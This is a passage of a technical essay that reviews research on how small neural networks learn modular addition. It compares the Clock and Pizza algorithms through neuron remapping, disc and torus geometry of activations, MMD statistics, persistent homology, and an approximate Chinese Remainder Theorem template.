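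This plot illustrates remapping well but is weak evidence that the networks are alike. The paper describes the neurons as arbitrary picks, and for a prime n any clean wave ends up at frequency 1 after remapping. More importantly, with b fixed, a simple neuron is a wave in a plus a constant, so the plot doesn't show whether its two phases are equal, which is what we most want to know. A neuron that carried the Clock's cos(w(a+b)) would also be a clean wave in a with b fixed at 5. Distinguishing these cases requires the full table and its two-dimensional transform.

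In Model A, McCracken and colleagues remapped one neuron from each of the three clusters, and all three then looked like simple neurons. They also remapped a whole cluster of 14 neurons of frequency 21. Every neuron then had frequency 1, but the waves were still offset from each other because remapping does not change their phases. When they plotted each neuron's phase for a against its phase for b, the 14 points formed an even grid. They saw such grids in only about half the cases and do not know why the phases are sometimes irregular.

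### Neurons that resist remapping

Some neurons contain a weaker wave at a second frequency. Remapping multiplies both frequencies by the same d, so it cannot bring both to 1. A neuron of frequency 17 with a weaker wave at 34 becomes a neuron of frequency 1 with a weaker wave at 2, and its curve looks lopsided. If the weaker wave is instead at 3, remapping moves it to 21, where it appears as a fast ripple.

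McCracken and colleagues tested how common this is by training 500 networks for each combination of architecture and width, from 512 to 16,384 neurons, with n = 59. They fitted each neuron with one frequency and then with two. As the networks became wider, the second frequency mattered less and the simple-neuron formula fitted better. But the two networks at the centre of the dispute have 512 neurons each, the narrowest width tested, where we should expect the most secondary waves.

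A small second peak can also be leakage. All clusters share one embedding table, so a strong cluster may leave a trace in another cluster's neurons. In the networks with n = 91, a simple neuron's main peak usually had a strength above 60, while these traces were mostly below 4. Waves at exactly twice the main frequency deserve more attention, because Yip and colleagues found that they can change the logits considerably. It therefore helps to report the share of variance at the main frequency next to any remapped plot.

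A few neurons have half-integer frequencies. After remapping, they look like half a wave, completing only half a turn as the input runs from 0 to n − 1, so the two ends don't meet. McCracken and colleagues call them "fine-tuning neurons". The Fourier transform has no entry for frequency ½, so it spreads such a wave over several whole-number frequencies, and step 2 of the procedure assigns the neuron to the strongest one.

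In one network with n = 91, a group of fine-tuning neurons contained the frequencies 42, 35, 28, 21, 14 and 7, from strongest to weakest. All are multiples of 7, so the neurons respond only to an input's remainder modulo 13. We would expect this order from a wave that repeats six and a half times over the 13 remainders. McCracken and colleagues found fine-tuning neurons in around a quarter of their runs, though their counting method was approximate and they do not know how the rate depends on the training settings.

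Fine-tuning neurons seem to matter little for accuracy. In the network that McCracken and colleagues tested, these neurons formed clusters of four, and deleting a whole cluster barely changed accuracy. This result comes from only one network, but it suggests that we can usually ignore such neurons when comparing two networks, as long as we repeat the deletion test on both.

In transformers with learnable attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found neurons that carry a wave in a + b. Remapping gives such a neuron frequency 1, like any other, but it becomes cos(2π(a+b)/n + φ), and no choice of step size can turn it into a sum of separate waves in a and b.

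## Comparing the shapes of first-layer activations

Remapping makes single neurons comparable, but a sum can't be identified from one neuron alone. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore compare whole frequency clusters. In a cluster of m neurons, each input pair (a, b) produces m preactivations, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space. With n = 59, each cluster gives a cloud of 3,481 points. If two networks' clouds have the same shape and each input pair has the same place in both, the two layers hold the same information about a and b at that frequency.

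### Why the cloud is a disc or a torus

Write w = 2πf/n as before. The angle-sum formula splits a simple neuron's preactivation into four terms:

cos(wa + φL) + cos(wb + φR) = cos φL · cos(wa) − sin φL · sin(wa) + cos φR · cos(wb) − sin φR · sin(wb).

Only cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) depend on the inputs. Every neuron in the cluster is a weighted sum of these four numbers, so the cloud has at most four dimensions, however many neurons there are. The points (cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb)) lie on a torus, because the first two coordinates trace one circle and the last two independently trace another.

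If a neuron has the same phase φ for both inputs, the terms combine into

cos φ · (cos(wa) + cos(wb)) − sin φ · (sin(wa) + sin(wb)).

The two brackets are the coordinates of the sum of the two input points, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. If every neuron in a cluster has equal phases, the cloud is a flat disc, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the vector-addition disc.

On a clock face (n = 12, f = 1), a neuron with both phases at 0° has the value 0.5 for the sum 10 + 3, and a neuron with both phases at −90° has the value 0.13. A third neuron with both phases at 45° adds no new dimension, because we can calculate its value, 0.26, from the other two. A neuron with phases 0° and −90° does add a dimension, because its value is 1.5 for 10 + 3 and −0.87 for 3 + 10, although both pairs have the same midpoint. The torus preserves this difference in input order, but the disc maps both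 orders to the same point, so for n = 59 the torus has 3,481 distinct points and the disc has only 1,770.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that, when training sets the phases at random, equal phases give exactly two dimensions with probability 1, and independent phases give exactly four. (Four dimensions require at least four neurons, though the theorem asks for only two.) The disc is also a linear projection of the torus:

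(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) ↦ (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄).

The theorem oversimplifies by treating every cluster without equal phases as a torus. If φL − φR is 90° for every neuron, the cloud is still a disc, because the offset only rotates one input's circle. If the phases are nearly equal, the cloud is four-dimensional but very thin in two dimensions.

We can measure how close a cluster is to either shape with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. Let δ = φL − φR for each neuron, and let ρ be the distance from the origin to the average of the points (cos δ, sin δ). If the neurons' phases are otherwise evenly spread round the circle, the first two components hold a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance. This share is 100% when each neuron's two phases are equal and 50% when they are independent, in which case four components hold 25% each.

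### The disc in a published Clock network

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied this analysis to one cluster from each of four networks. They used two networks of their own, an MLP-Add and an MLP-Concat, and the trained Pizza and Clock models that Zhong and colleagues had put online. The clusters from the Pizza and Clock models had frequencies 17 and 21.

The first two components explained more than 99% of the variance in MLP-Add, the Pizza model, and the Clock model. In MLP-Concat, four components explained about 25% each. Both results match the theorem. If phase differences caused all of the remaining 1%, they would typically be no more than about 11°, or two steps out of 59 after remapping.

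The percentage alone does not exclude the Clock algorithm, because neurons that carried cos(w(a+b)) with various phases would also form a two-dimensional cloud. That cloud would be a hollow circle in which all pairs with the same sum share a point, whereas the plotted points of the Clock model fill a disc. This is the most direct evidence in the dispute, because it comes from a network that Zhong and colleagues presented as an example of the Clock algorithm, but it covers only one of that network's frequencies. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, the attention heads multiplied the inputs at some frequencies and mostly added them at others, so a disc at frequency 21 is weak evidence about the remaining clusters.

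Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also added up each cluster's activations after the ReLU. In the three networks with discs, the total was highest for a = b and fell smoothly as the inputs moved apart. In MLP-Concat it was about the same for every pair. This follows from the phases, because for neurons with equal phases the total is proportional to |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, the factor Zhong and colleagues used to define the Pizza. Finding this factor in the first layer of their Clock model is surprising, but it isn't separate evidence, since the disc also results from equal phases.

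### Where neurons peak across hundreds of trainings

Four clusters cannot show what training usually produces. For this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues define the phase alignment distribution of an architecture. One draws from it as follows:

1. Train a network with one hidden layer from a random starting point.
2. Pick one of its neurons at random.
3. Record the input pair (a, b) that activates the neuron most.

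A simple neuron peaks where wa = −φL and wb = −φR, so its peak is on the line a = b if its two phases are equal. A constant phase difference would move the whole cluster's peaks to a parallel line, so it can be detected from the peaks, though not from the principal components.

The reported number of trained networks is 703. In MLP-Add, every peak was on the line, as the architecture requires. In both kinds of transformer, the peaks were concentrated near the line, though they were somewhat more spread out with learnable attention. In MLP-Concat, there were peaks all over the table. The architectures were in the same order in histograms of the peaks' distance from the line.

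To put numbers on these comparisons, they used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a measure of similarity between two points, here

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for points much further apart than σ. For two distributions P and Q,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The first two terms are the average similarity within each distribution and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel. If every draw from P is one point and every draw from Q is another point at distance σ, the MMD is 0.89. As the two points move further apart, it approaches √2, or about 1.41, which is the maximum.

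They tested significance by pooling the two samples, splitting the pool at random many times, and counting how often a random split gave as large an MMD as the real one. Every difference between architectures was significant, including those between the two kinds of transformer, and the largest p-value in any of their tables is 0.0084. But they drew 20,000 peaks for each architecture, which is enough to make even a trivial difference significant. The test also probably overstates the significance, because neurons from the same network are not independent. The claim that the two transformers are alike therefore has to be judged by the size of the difference.

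### How large the differences are

The MMDs for different measurements are not on a common scale, because σ is the median distance between the pooled points, which changes with each comparison. It is safer to compare the MMD between the two transformers with the MMD between two architectures that everyone agrees are different. The last column shows the first MMD divided by the second.

| Measurement | Constant and learnable attention | MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | Ratio |
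|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a neuron's peak | 0.034 | 0.289 | 0.12 |
| Distance of the peak from a = b | 0.071 | 0.951 | 0.07 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.208 | 1.249 | 0.17 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.775 | 1.347 | 0.58 |

(For the last two rows, the MMD takes into account each network's average score and the spread around it, so the values differ slightly from those for averages alone.)

The 0.034 looks tiny partly because σ is large. Peaks spread along the line or over the whole table are a median of roughly 24 to 30 steps apart, and with a σ that large, a shift of two or three steps barely changes the result. Even so, the first three ratios support Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues. The transformers differ from each other much less than MLP-Add differs from MLP-Concat, both in the positions of the peaks and in how the right answer's logit depends on a − b.

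Gradient symmetricity gives a different result, with a gap more than half as large as the one between the two MLPs. The other three measurements use only the network's values on the 3,481 actual input pairs, but gradient symmetricity also depends on how learnable attention responds to slightly altered embeddings. A comparison of shapes does not capture this response, though a causal test might.

The case for grouping MLP-Add with the transformers is weaker. Its MMD from constant attention is 0.097 for the position of the peak and 0.303 for the distance from the line. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues located each neuron by the centre of its activity instead of its peak, the MMD for distance from the line rose to 0.773. On that measure, constant attention is further from MLP-Add than from MLP-Concat (0.702). This is partly an artefact, since MLP-Add's distances are all exactly 0, but it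 fits poorly with their section heading, which calls the three architectures "nearly the same".

The architectures also differed in their training settings. The weight decay penalty was 0.0001 for both MLPs, 0.000025 for learnable attention and 0.000001 for constant attention, and the learning rates differed by up to a factor of three. Some of the differences in the table may come from these settings rather than the architectures.

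### Values that disagree within the preprint

Several details of the experiment are uncertain, because the preprint gives two versions of them.

| Detail | One place | Another place |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | 703 in total | 703 of each architecture, so 2,812 |
| Neurons in the hidden layer | 1,024 | 512 |
| MMD between the transformers' peaks | 0.0237 | 0.0338 |
| MMD between the transformers' centres of activity | 0.0181 | 0.0210 |

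The MMDs are small in both versions, so the conclusion about the transformers holds either way. The number of neurons matters more, because extra width favours the Pizza. Width could explain some of the similarity if the hidden layers had 1,024 neurons, but not if they had 512, like the standard models of Zhong and colleagues.

The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026 makes the same claim as the preprint's. A summary of that version on a third-party website repeats the total of 703 networks and the two smaller MMDs, and also lists similarity scores that do not appear in the preprint.

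### Counting holes

Topology offers a way to compare clouds without fitting a formula to them. The Betti numbers of a shape count its separate pieces, independent loops and enclosed voids. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0) and a circle has (1, 1, 0). A torus has (1, 2, 1), because one loop runs round the tube, another round the hole in the middle, and the surface encloses a void.

A finite set of points has no holes in the strict sense, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used persistent homology. This method joins points within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases the distance, and tracks the holes as they appear and close. Holes that last over a wide range of distances count as real. The researchers applied the method to networks with one, two and three hidden layers, training 100 of each kind.

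In the first layer, MLP-Add and both transformers mostly formed discs, while MLP-Concat formed tori. From the second layer on, MLP-Add and the transformers formed either discs or circles, whereas MLP-Concat went directly from tori to circles. The two kinds of transformer gave nearly identical results, except that the ones with learnable attention formed fewer discs in the later layers.

The method sometimes reported a disc even for the logits. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked some of these cases by hand and found that each was a ring with a hole too small for the software to detect. The Pizza formula explains why the hole is so small. At one frequency, a perfect Pizza's logits place each pair at the angle w(a+b) and at the distance |cos(w(a−b)/2)| from the centre. For n = 59 this gives 30 rings of 59 points each, and the innermost has a radius of only 0.027, so the hole is about as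 wide as the gap between neighbouring rings. An accompanying Pizza would move the inner rings outwards and make the hole easy to find. Whether the software reports a disc or a circle may therefore depend on how well a network has covered the Pizza's blind spots, which is one of the differences between the Clock and the Pizza we wanted to study.

The same calculation shows that comparing shapes can miss the main step of an algorithm. The midpoints in the first layer also form 30 rings of 59 points, with the same 30 radii. The Pizza's main step is to double every angle between the first layer and the logits, yet this barely changes the shape. We can see the doubling only if we mark each point with its sum. Pairs with the same sum lie on both sides of the centre in the first layer, but all on one side in the logits.

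### Whether the assumption rules out the Clock

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that the Clock's representation cannot occur under their theorem's conditions, and conclude that it "does not occur naturally in practice". The first claim follows from the theorem's assumption that neurons are simple, since simple neurons contain none of the products that the Clock needs. The conclusion about practice depends entirely on evidence that real neurons are simple.

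The phase alignment distributions can't provide this evidence. A neuron that carried only cos(w(a+b) + φ) would have its highest value at all 59 pairs with a certain sum, and small irregularities would determine which pair counted as the peak. The neuron would therefore look like a simple neuron with unequal phases. The principal components and the Betti numbers are better tests because neither depends on the neurons being simple, and a Clock in the first layer would have appeared as a circle in both.

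McCracken and colleagues provided further support by fitting formulas to individual neurons. According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, the simple neuron remained the best fit for the first layer of transformers across different depths and learning rates and 12 weight decay settings. The best fit can still leave out a smaller term, such as the wave in a + b that a few first-layer neurons carry under learnable attention. In the plot of summed activations, these neurons produce faint patches away from the line a = b that are absent for the other three networks.

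Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain these neurons by treating attention as a weak non-linearity. It can multiply the inputs to some extent but, unlike the later ReLU layers, not strongly enough to give every neuron in a cluster a wave in a + b. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that part of the Clock's second step occurs in the first layer.

The similarity scores in the unofficial summary help estimate how large this part is. They are computed with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the positions of the same inputs in two clouds. The score is 1 if one cloud is a rotated or uniformly resized copy of the other, and 0 if their coordinates are uncorrelated.

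| First layer compared with | MLP-Add | Constant attention | Learnable attention | MLP-Concat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.974 | 0.707 |
| Torus | 0.706 | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.994 |
| Clock's circle | about 0 | about 0 | 0.012 | about 0 |

The figures are second-hand, but they fit the theory closely. A perfect disc and a perfect torus have a CKA of 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, which almost exactly matches MLP-Add's score against the torus and MLP-Concat's score against the disc. For a disc with a small added wave in a + b, the score against the Clock's circle roughly equals that wave's share of the variance. The 0.012 therefore suggests that waves in a + b account for about 1% of the first layer's variance under learnable attention. If 0.012 is an average, the share could be much larger in individual clusters.

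The table also helps test the proposal that gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance only detect unequal phases. If a cluster's phases were unequal, its score against the torus would be more than 0.707 times its score against the disc. The ratio is 0.707 for both transformers, so something else seems to cause their small departures from the disc. The peaks away from the line a = b in the phase alignment distributions may come mostly from weak neurons, which count as much as strong ones in those distributions but hardly affect the CKA. If so, unequal phases cannot explain the large difference in gradient symmetricity between the two transformers.

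### Whether a disc and a torus can count as the same

Published versions of the equivalence claim differ in strength. The abstract of an earlier workshop paper by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, calls Clock and Pizza circuits topologically and geometrically equivalent. The evidence largely supports this for the first layers of the two transformers. The equivalence does not extend to MLP-Concat, because a torus has two loops and a void, while a disc has neither. The preprint includes all four architectures by relying on the disc being a projection of the torus. The abstract of a Fields Institute talk, *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, accordingly adds "(or projections of)" to its claim that the manifolds are equivalent.

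The reasoning behind this looser criterion is a hypothesis about the whole network. Two inputs on circles define a point on a torus, and the answer is a point on a circle. Modular addition is then the map

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) ↦ (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃),

which sends the angles wa and wb to w(a+b). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all four architectures approximate this map and differ only in the shapes they pass through on the way. The endpoints are well supported, since the summary gives the logits of all four a CKA of 0.93 or more with the circle. But the map is simply the Clock's second step, and any accurate network that starts and ends with circles must reproduce it on the actual inputs. Agreement about the endpoints cannot decide whether the routes between them are the same algorithm.

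There is a topological reason to distinguish the routes. If b is fixed and a moves once round its circle, treated as continuous, the answer also goes once round its circle. On the torus, the formula above maps a's loop continuously to the answer's loop. In the disc, the midpoint traces a smaller circle through the centre, and any loop in a disc can shrink to a point. If a continuous function gave the right direction everywhere on the disc, the answer's loop could also shrink to a point without leaving its circle, which is impossible. A network that goes through the disc must therefore have a point where it favours no answer. In the Pizza this is the blind spot at the centre, which other frequencies can cover. A network that goes through the torus has no such obstacle, which agrees with the remark by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues that MLP-Concat is more efficient.

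The projection criterion also needs a lower limit. The map that keeps only x₁ and x₂ is a linear projection of the torus, but a layer with this shape contains no information about b. More generally, the angle-sum formula makes every cluster of simple neurons a linear image of the torus, whatever its phases, so finding that a network learns "a torus or a projection of it" adds nothing to finding that its neurons are simple. The criterion does rule out a layer that holds the Clock's circle, because no weighted sum of separate waves in a and b produces a wave in a + b. It is therefore a good test of whether a first layer adds or multiplies, but it can't reliably show whether two networks that both add then use the result in the same way.

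In another workshop abstract, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues partly address what happens after the first layer, writing that both kinds of transformer contain "Pizza" neurons in that layer and "Clock" terms in later layers and in the logits. On this account, the two names describe stages of one computation. But *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of transformers that learn modular multiplication, still presents the Clock and the Pizza as evidence that one task can have multiple algorithmic solutions, although it cites the attempt by McCracken and colleagues to unify them.

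## One abstract algorithm for all the solutions

The claim that the networks share an algorithm can rest on a common template as well as on shapes. McCracken and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) claim that MLPs and transformers all follow the template mentioned earlier, the "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem".

### Adding by remainders

The exact Chinese Remainder Theorem applies when n is a product of whole numbers that share no factors. It states that a number's remainders on division by those factors determine the number modulo n. Take n = 91 = 7 × 13, and suppose a number leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and the only number below 91 on both lists is 10. (The main text of the paper misprints the 13 as 3, but an appendix has it right.)

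The theorem lets us add numbers by adding their remainders. To compute 40 + 61 modulo 91, we take remainders modulo 7 and 13, which are 5 and 1 for 40, and 5 and 9 for 61. Modulo 7 the sum is 5 + 5 = 10, which leaves 3, and modulo 13 it is 1 + 9 = 10. The only number from 0 to 90 with remainders 3 and 10 is 10, which agrees with 101 − 91.

Each list of candidates is a coset, the set of all numbers below n that leave the same remainder when divided by some factor of n. For n = 6, the cosets modulo 3 are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Waves can mark cosets because they repeat. With n = 91, a wave of frequency 7 repeats every 13 numbers, so it has the same height at 10, 23 and 36.

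McCracken and colleagues describe a network that would do exactly this. It has 13 neurons of frequency 7, one for each remainder modulo 13, and 7 neurons of frequency 13, one for each remainder modulo 7. Each neuron fires only if a + b has its remainder, and then adds one vote to every answer in its coset. For 40 + 61, the answer 10 gets two votes, 18 other numbers get one, and the remaining 72 get none.

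A simple neuron can't detect one remainder of a + b, even with a constant added. Its preactivation is a response to a plus a response to b, so if it fires for some b at one value of a, it also fires for that b at any a with a larger response. To detect one remainder of a + b, it would have to fire for entirely different values of b when the remainder of a changes. The construction therefore starts from waves in a + b and doesn't specify how a network computes them from separate waves in a and b. The Clock and the Pizza differ in this step.

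### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues first expected networks with a composite modulus to learn the exact theorem. But many networks learned only one frequency that divides n, alongside others that don't, and the two kinds of neuron behaved alike. For a prime such as 59, the theorem cannot split the task at all. They therefore loosened the definition of a coset to

{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d},

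where d is the step size used in neuron remapping. An approximate coset thus contains the numbers within k₁ steps of c in one direction and k₂ in the other. For n = 7 and f = 3, the step size is 5, and one step either way from 0 gives {2, 0, 5}. These are exactly the numbers at which the wave of frequency 3 with its peak at 0 is positive.

Comparing n = 66 with n = 67 at frequency 11 shows the difference between the two kinds of coset. At n = 66, the wave has height 1 at the 11 multiples of 6, height 0.5 at the 22 numbers next to them, and negative height everywhere else. At n = 67, one step moves six places backwards, and the height falls gradually from 1 to 0.996, then 0.98, staying positive for 16 steps in either direction. Both waves are positive at 33 numbers, but the neuron responds identically to whole groups of numbers at n = 66 and only similarly to numbers a few steps apart at n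 = 67.

Approximate cosets are useful for addition because steps add up. For example, a neuron with n = 59, f = 15 and d = 4 might peak at a = 10 and b = 20 and have its largest outgoing weight to the answer 30. The inputs 14 and 28 are one and two steps from their peaks, and their sum, 42, is three steps from 30. When both inputs are only a few steps from their peaks, the correct answer is only a few steps from 30, so the neuron increases that answer's logit.

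The neuron may lower the right answer's score if only one input is close. For the inputs 31 and 20, its two waves have values of −0.53 and 1, so it fires. But the right answer, 51, is 20 steps from 30, and the neuron's weight to it is −0.53. This does no harm as long as the cluster contains enough neurons with different phases, because their contributions add up to a wave that peaks at the right answer.

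### The votes in a trained network

The abstract algorithm has three steps:

1. Choose on the order of log n frequencies at random.
2. For each frequency, use neurons with different phases to mark approximate cosets that contain the answer.
3. Add up the contributions to each logit and take the highest.

McCracken and colleagues trained one network with n = 91 that had clusters at frequencies 35, 25 and 8, and a cluster of four fine-tuning neurons whose strongest frequency was 42. Frequencies 35 and 42 share the factor 7 with 91, so they mark exact cosets, but they distinguish only remainders modulo 13. The exact theorem also requires remainders modulo 7, which no cluster provides.

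The other two frequencies do that job approximately. Six other numbers have the same remainder modulo 13 as the right answer. If we add waves of equal strength at frequencies 25 and 8, the right answer scores 2 and the other six score at most 0.40. So the network combines an exact coset with approximate ones, and the right answer still gets the highest score.

### How many frequencies are enough

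To estimate how many frequencies this takes, McCracken and colleagues assume that every frequency contributes a wave of equal strength. The logit for answer k is then

h(k) = Σ cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n),

summed over m random frequencies. This is a sum of Clock logits, and the right answer scores m. Their theorem has two parameters: δ, the required lead as a share of m, and ρ, the required probability of success. If

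m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm.

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 8.16 + 3.22 = 11.37 and the denominator is 3.45 − 1 = 2.45. The result is 4.65, so five frequencies are enough. For n = 4,999, the same calculation gives nine of the 2,499 available frequencies.

The proof, which its authors call a heuristic, turns the question into geometry. Consider a wrong answer that is j places from the right one. At frequency f it falls short of the right answer by 1 − cos(2πfj/n), or about 2π²x², where x is the distance from fj/n to the nearest whole number. Over all m frequencies, the shortfall is 2π² times the squared distance from the point (f₁j/n, …, f_m j/n) to the nearest point with whole-number coordinates. The wrong answer comes too close only if this distance is below √(δm/2π²).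 For random frequencies, the chance of that is roughly the volume of an m-dimensional ball with this radius. Multiplying by the n/2 values of j that need checking gives an upper estimate for the chance of failure,

(n/2) · (δm/2π)^(m/2) / Γ(m/2 + 1),

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. With n = 59 and δ = 0.1, this is 23% for three frequencies, 6% for four and 1.6% for five. Four would therefore do. The theorem requires five because a last simplification overstates the risk.

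Training can also do better than chance. The lead calculated earlier for Model A's three frequencies, 1.06, is 0.35 of the maximum score rather than 0.1.

With ρ = 0.5 and δ ≈ 0.156, the condition becomes m > ln n, or about 4.5 for n = 91. McCracken and colleagues note that this is close to the number of clusters they found, but they also admit that it is unclear which values of δ and ρ describe real networks. The logarithmic growth is therefore the firm part of the prediction, since the exact number depends heavily on those values.

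### Frequency counts as n grows

To test the growth, McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in MLPs with moduli from 3 to 4,999 and in both kinds of transformer with moduli from 7 to 4,013. The moduli included primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors, such as 720. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well for all three architectures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues add in their workshop abstract that the curves for the two transformers have nearly identical constants.

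This is the best evidence for the claim, because the theory could have failed here. If the networks had needed a fixed share of all frequencies, the largest ones would have learned hundreds. But the training settings also changed with n. For MLPs, the weight decay penalty fell from 0.005 at the smallest modulus to 0.0000005 at the largest, and the number of neurons grew in proportion to n. Separate experiments at n = 91 showed that wider layers learn fewer frequencies, so the settings may have influenced the shape of the curve.

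The theorem also gives a sufficient number of frequencies, so a network with fewer doesn't contradict it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that for an odd prime n and any prescribed non-zero frequencies, even just one, a ReLU network of simple neurons with random phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. McCracken and colleagues found trained networks with one frequency, but only rarely and at the edge of the settings they searched. As with the Clock, more frequencies mainly increase the right answer's lead over the other answers.

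Deeper networks learned slightly fewer frequencies, yet had a lower loss and larger leads. McCracken and colleagues suggest that neurons in later layers repeat the first layer's calculation and so correct its errors, as in an error-correcting code. If so, the lead depends on depth as well as the number of frequencies.

The connection with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is weaker than the logarithm suggests. McCracken and colleagues point out that a number n has at most about log n factors, so the theorem also needs at most about log n parts. But the parts must share no factors, so the theorem splits 66 into three parts and 91 into two, and it can't split 59 or 64 at all. If networks followed the theorem, the number of frequencies they use would rise and fall with the factors of n. The measured counts grow smoothly, and McCracken and colleagues themselves conclude that the choice of modulus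 has little effect on what networks learn. The number of frequencies seems to depend instead on how many wrong answers the networks have to rule out.

### The preference for exact cosets at n = 66

A more specific test is whether networks favour exact cosets when the modulus allows them. Applying the theorem exactly to 66 = 2 × 3 × 11 would use frequencies 33, 22 and 6, which give the remainders modulo 2, 3 and 11. McCracken and colleagues trained 5,000 networks at this modulus, with one or four hidden layers, and found that every architecture favoured frequencies with exact cosets. They call this "strong evidence" that networks tend towards the solution the theorem describes.

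At n = 91, the 100,000 networks mentioned earlier showed no such preference. They learned every frequency about equally often, as networks did at the prime 89. McCracken and colleagues call this strong evidence too, this time that networks do the same thing with prime and composite moduli. Either observation may be informative, but if a preference and its absence both count in favour of a theory, the theory makes no prediction about preferences.

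A simpler explanation fits both moduli. The small clusters at frequencies 22 and 33 suggest that waves with only two or three classes are easy to represent, so networks may be more likely to use cosets when there are very few of them. No frequency at n = 91 has fewer than seven classes. Counting frequencies at other composite moduli, with and without small factors, would help test this.

### From half of all frequencies to a handful

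Earlier work on one-hot networks had found far more frequencies. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave explicit weights for a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their preactivations. Squaring the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b produces their product, and with it a wave in a + b:

(cos(wa + φL) + cos(wb + φR))² = cos(w(a+b) + φL + φR) + other terms.

The outgoing weights form a wave with phase φL + φR, so the first term adds up across neurons to favour the right answer. The other terms have random phases and largely cancel. The solution uses every frequency, and additional neurons only repeat frequencies with new phases. Gromov found that ordinary gradient descent reaches nearly the same weights, even without weight decay.

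Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explain why all the frequencies appear. The margin is the smallest amount by which the right answer's score exceeds a wrong answer's on any input pair, with the total size of the weights held fixed. The researchers proved that if the modulus n is prime and such a squaring network has at least 4(n − 1) neurons, every solution with the largest possible margin uses every frequency from 1 to (n − 1)/2, and each neuron uses only one. The result depends on a particular way of measuring the size of the weights. When they trained networks with a small penalty on that size, the margins approached the theoretical maximum.

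These results seemed to conflict with those of Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues, who had found only a few frequencies in transformers. McCracken and colleagues explained the difference by training MLPs with moduli from 59 to 66. Networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer learned about n/2 frequencies, as in Gromov's solution. Adding a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding reduced the number to a handful.

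They do not know why this happens, and they say the networks may be learning something different that everyone has missed. Weight decay might be the reason. When a network multiplies two weight matrices, a penalty on both favours products with few independent directions, and each additional frequency adds directions. This would also explain why embeddings and depth have the same effect, but it needs testing. Lack of room can't be the reason, since an embedding with 128 entries could hold all 29 circles for n = 59.

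A network can contain a frequency without depending on it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* ranks the input frequencies of networks with n = 31 by strength and counts how many are needed to recover 95% of the test accuracy. Networks trained in the usual way, by backpropagation with the Adam optimiser, needed an average of 6.7 of the 15 frequencies, while those trained with a different learning rule, DFC, needed 9.3. So the number of frequencies needed also depends on the learning rule, even when n stays the same.

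The one-hot networks fit poorly with the claim of a universal algorithm, because they use about n/2 frequencies and the first step of the template calls for about log n. McCracken and colleagues' abstract limits the logarithmic count to networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer, but it still describes MLPs and transformers as universally implementing the algorithm. To include the one-hot networks, we have to drop the count, which is the template's most testable part. He and colleagues describe a one-hidden-layer network as a "majority vote" of waves with different frequencies and phases, a description that covers the one-hot case without mentioning remainders.

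### Which networks the template excludes

In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues concede that every sinusoidal function satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. They reply that they designed the definition to match what neurons learn, and that most of the paper is devoted to showing that neurons are sinusoidal. This defence is fair, and the evidence is substantial. It includes tests in which networks stayed accurate after fitted sine waves replaced their neurons. But it is evidence for simple neurons, and the theorem about cosets adds no further restriction.

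The theorem is looser still for later layers, where it states that neurons activate on linear combinations of approximate cosets. With n = 59 and d = 4, subtracting {6, 10, 14} from {6, 10, 14, 18} leaves only 18. Any single number can be isolated this way, so any list of values over the numbers 0 to 58 is a linear combination of approximate cosets.

The template is broad enough to include a constructed network that has no circles in its input and no separate waves in a and b. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) studies networks whose neurons apply a sine instead of ReLU. Such a neuron can add the inputs as ordinary whole numbers, multiply the total by 2π/n and take the sine. Totals that differ by n have the same sine, so the neuron needs no separate step to wrap the sum around. Its output is positive on an approximate coset of answers with step size 1.

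| Accurate network | Do its neurons mark approximate cosets? | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Clock or Pizza transformer | yes | about log n |
| One-hot MLP with one hidden layer | yes | about n/2 |
| Network that adds first and then takes the sine | yes | as few as one |
| Squaring network without dominant frequencies | no | many in each neuron |
| Memorised table | not in general | none in particular |

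The case in the fourth row is possible. Morwani and colleagues constructed a squaring network that fits every input pair even though its weights are not concentrated on a few frequencies. Its margin is smaller, and they say this is why training does not find it.

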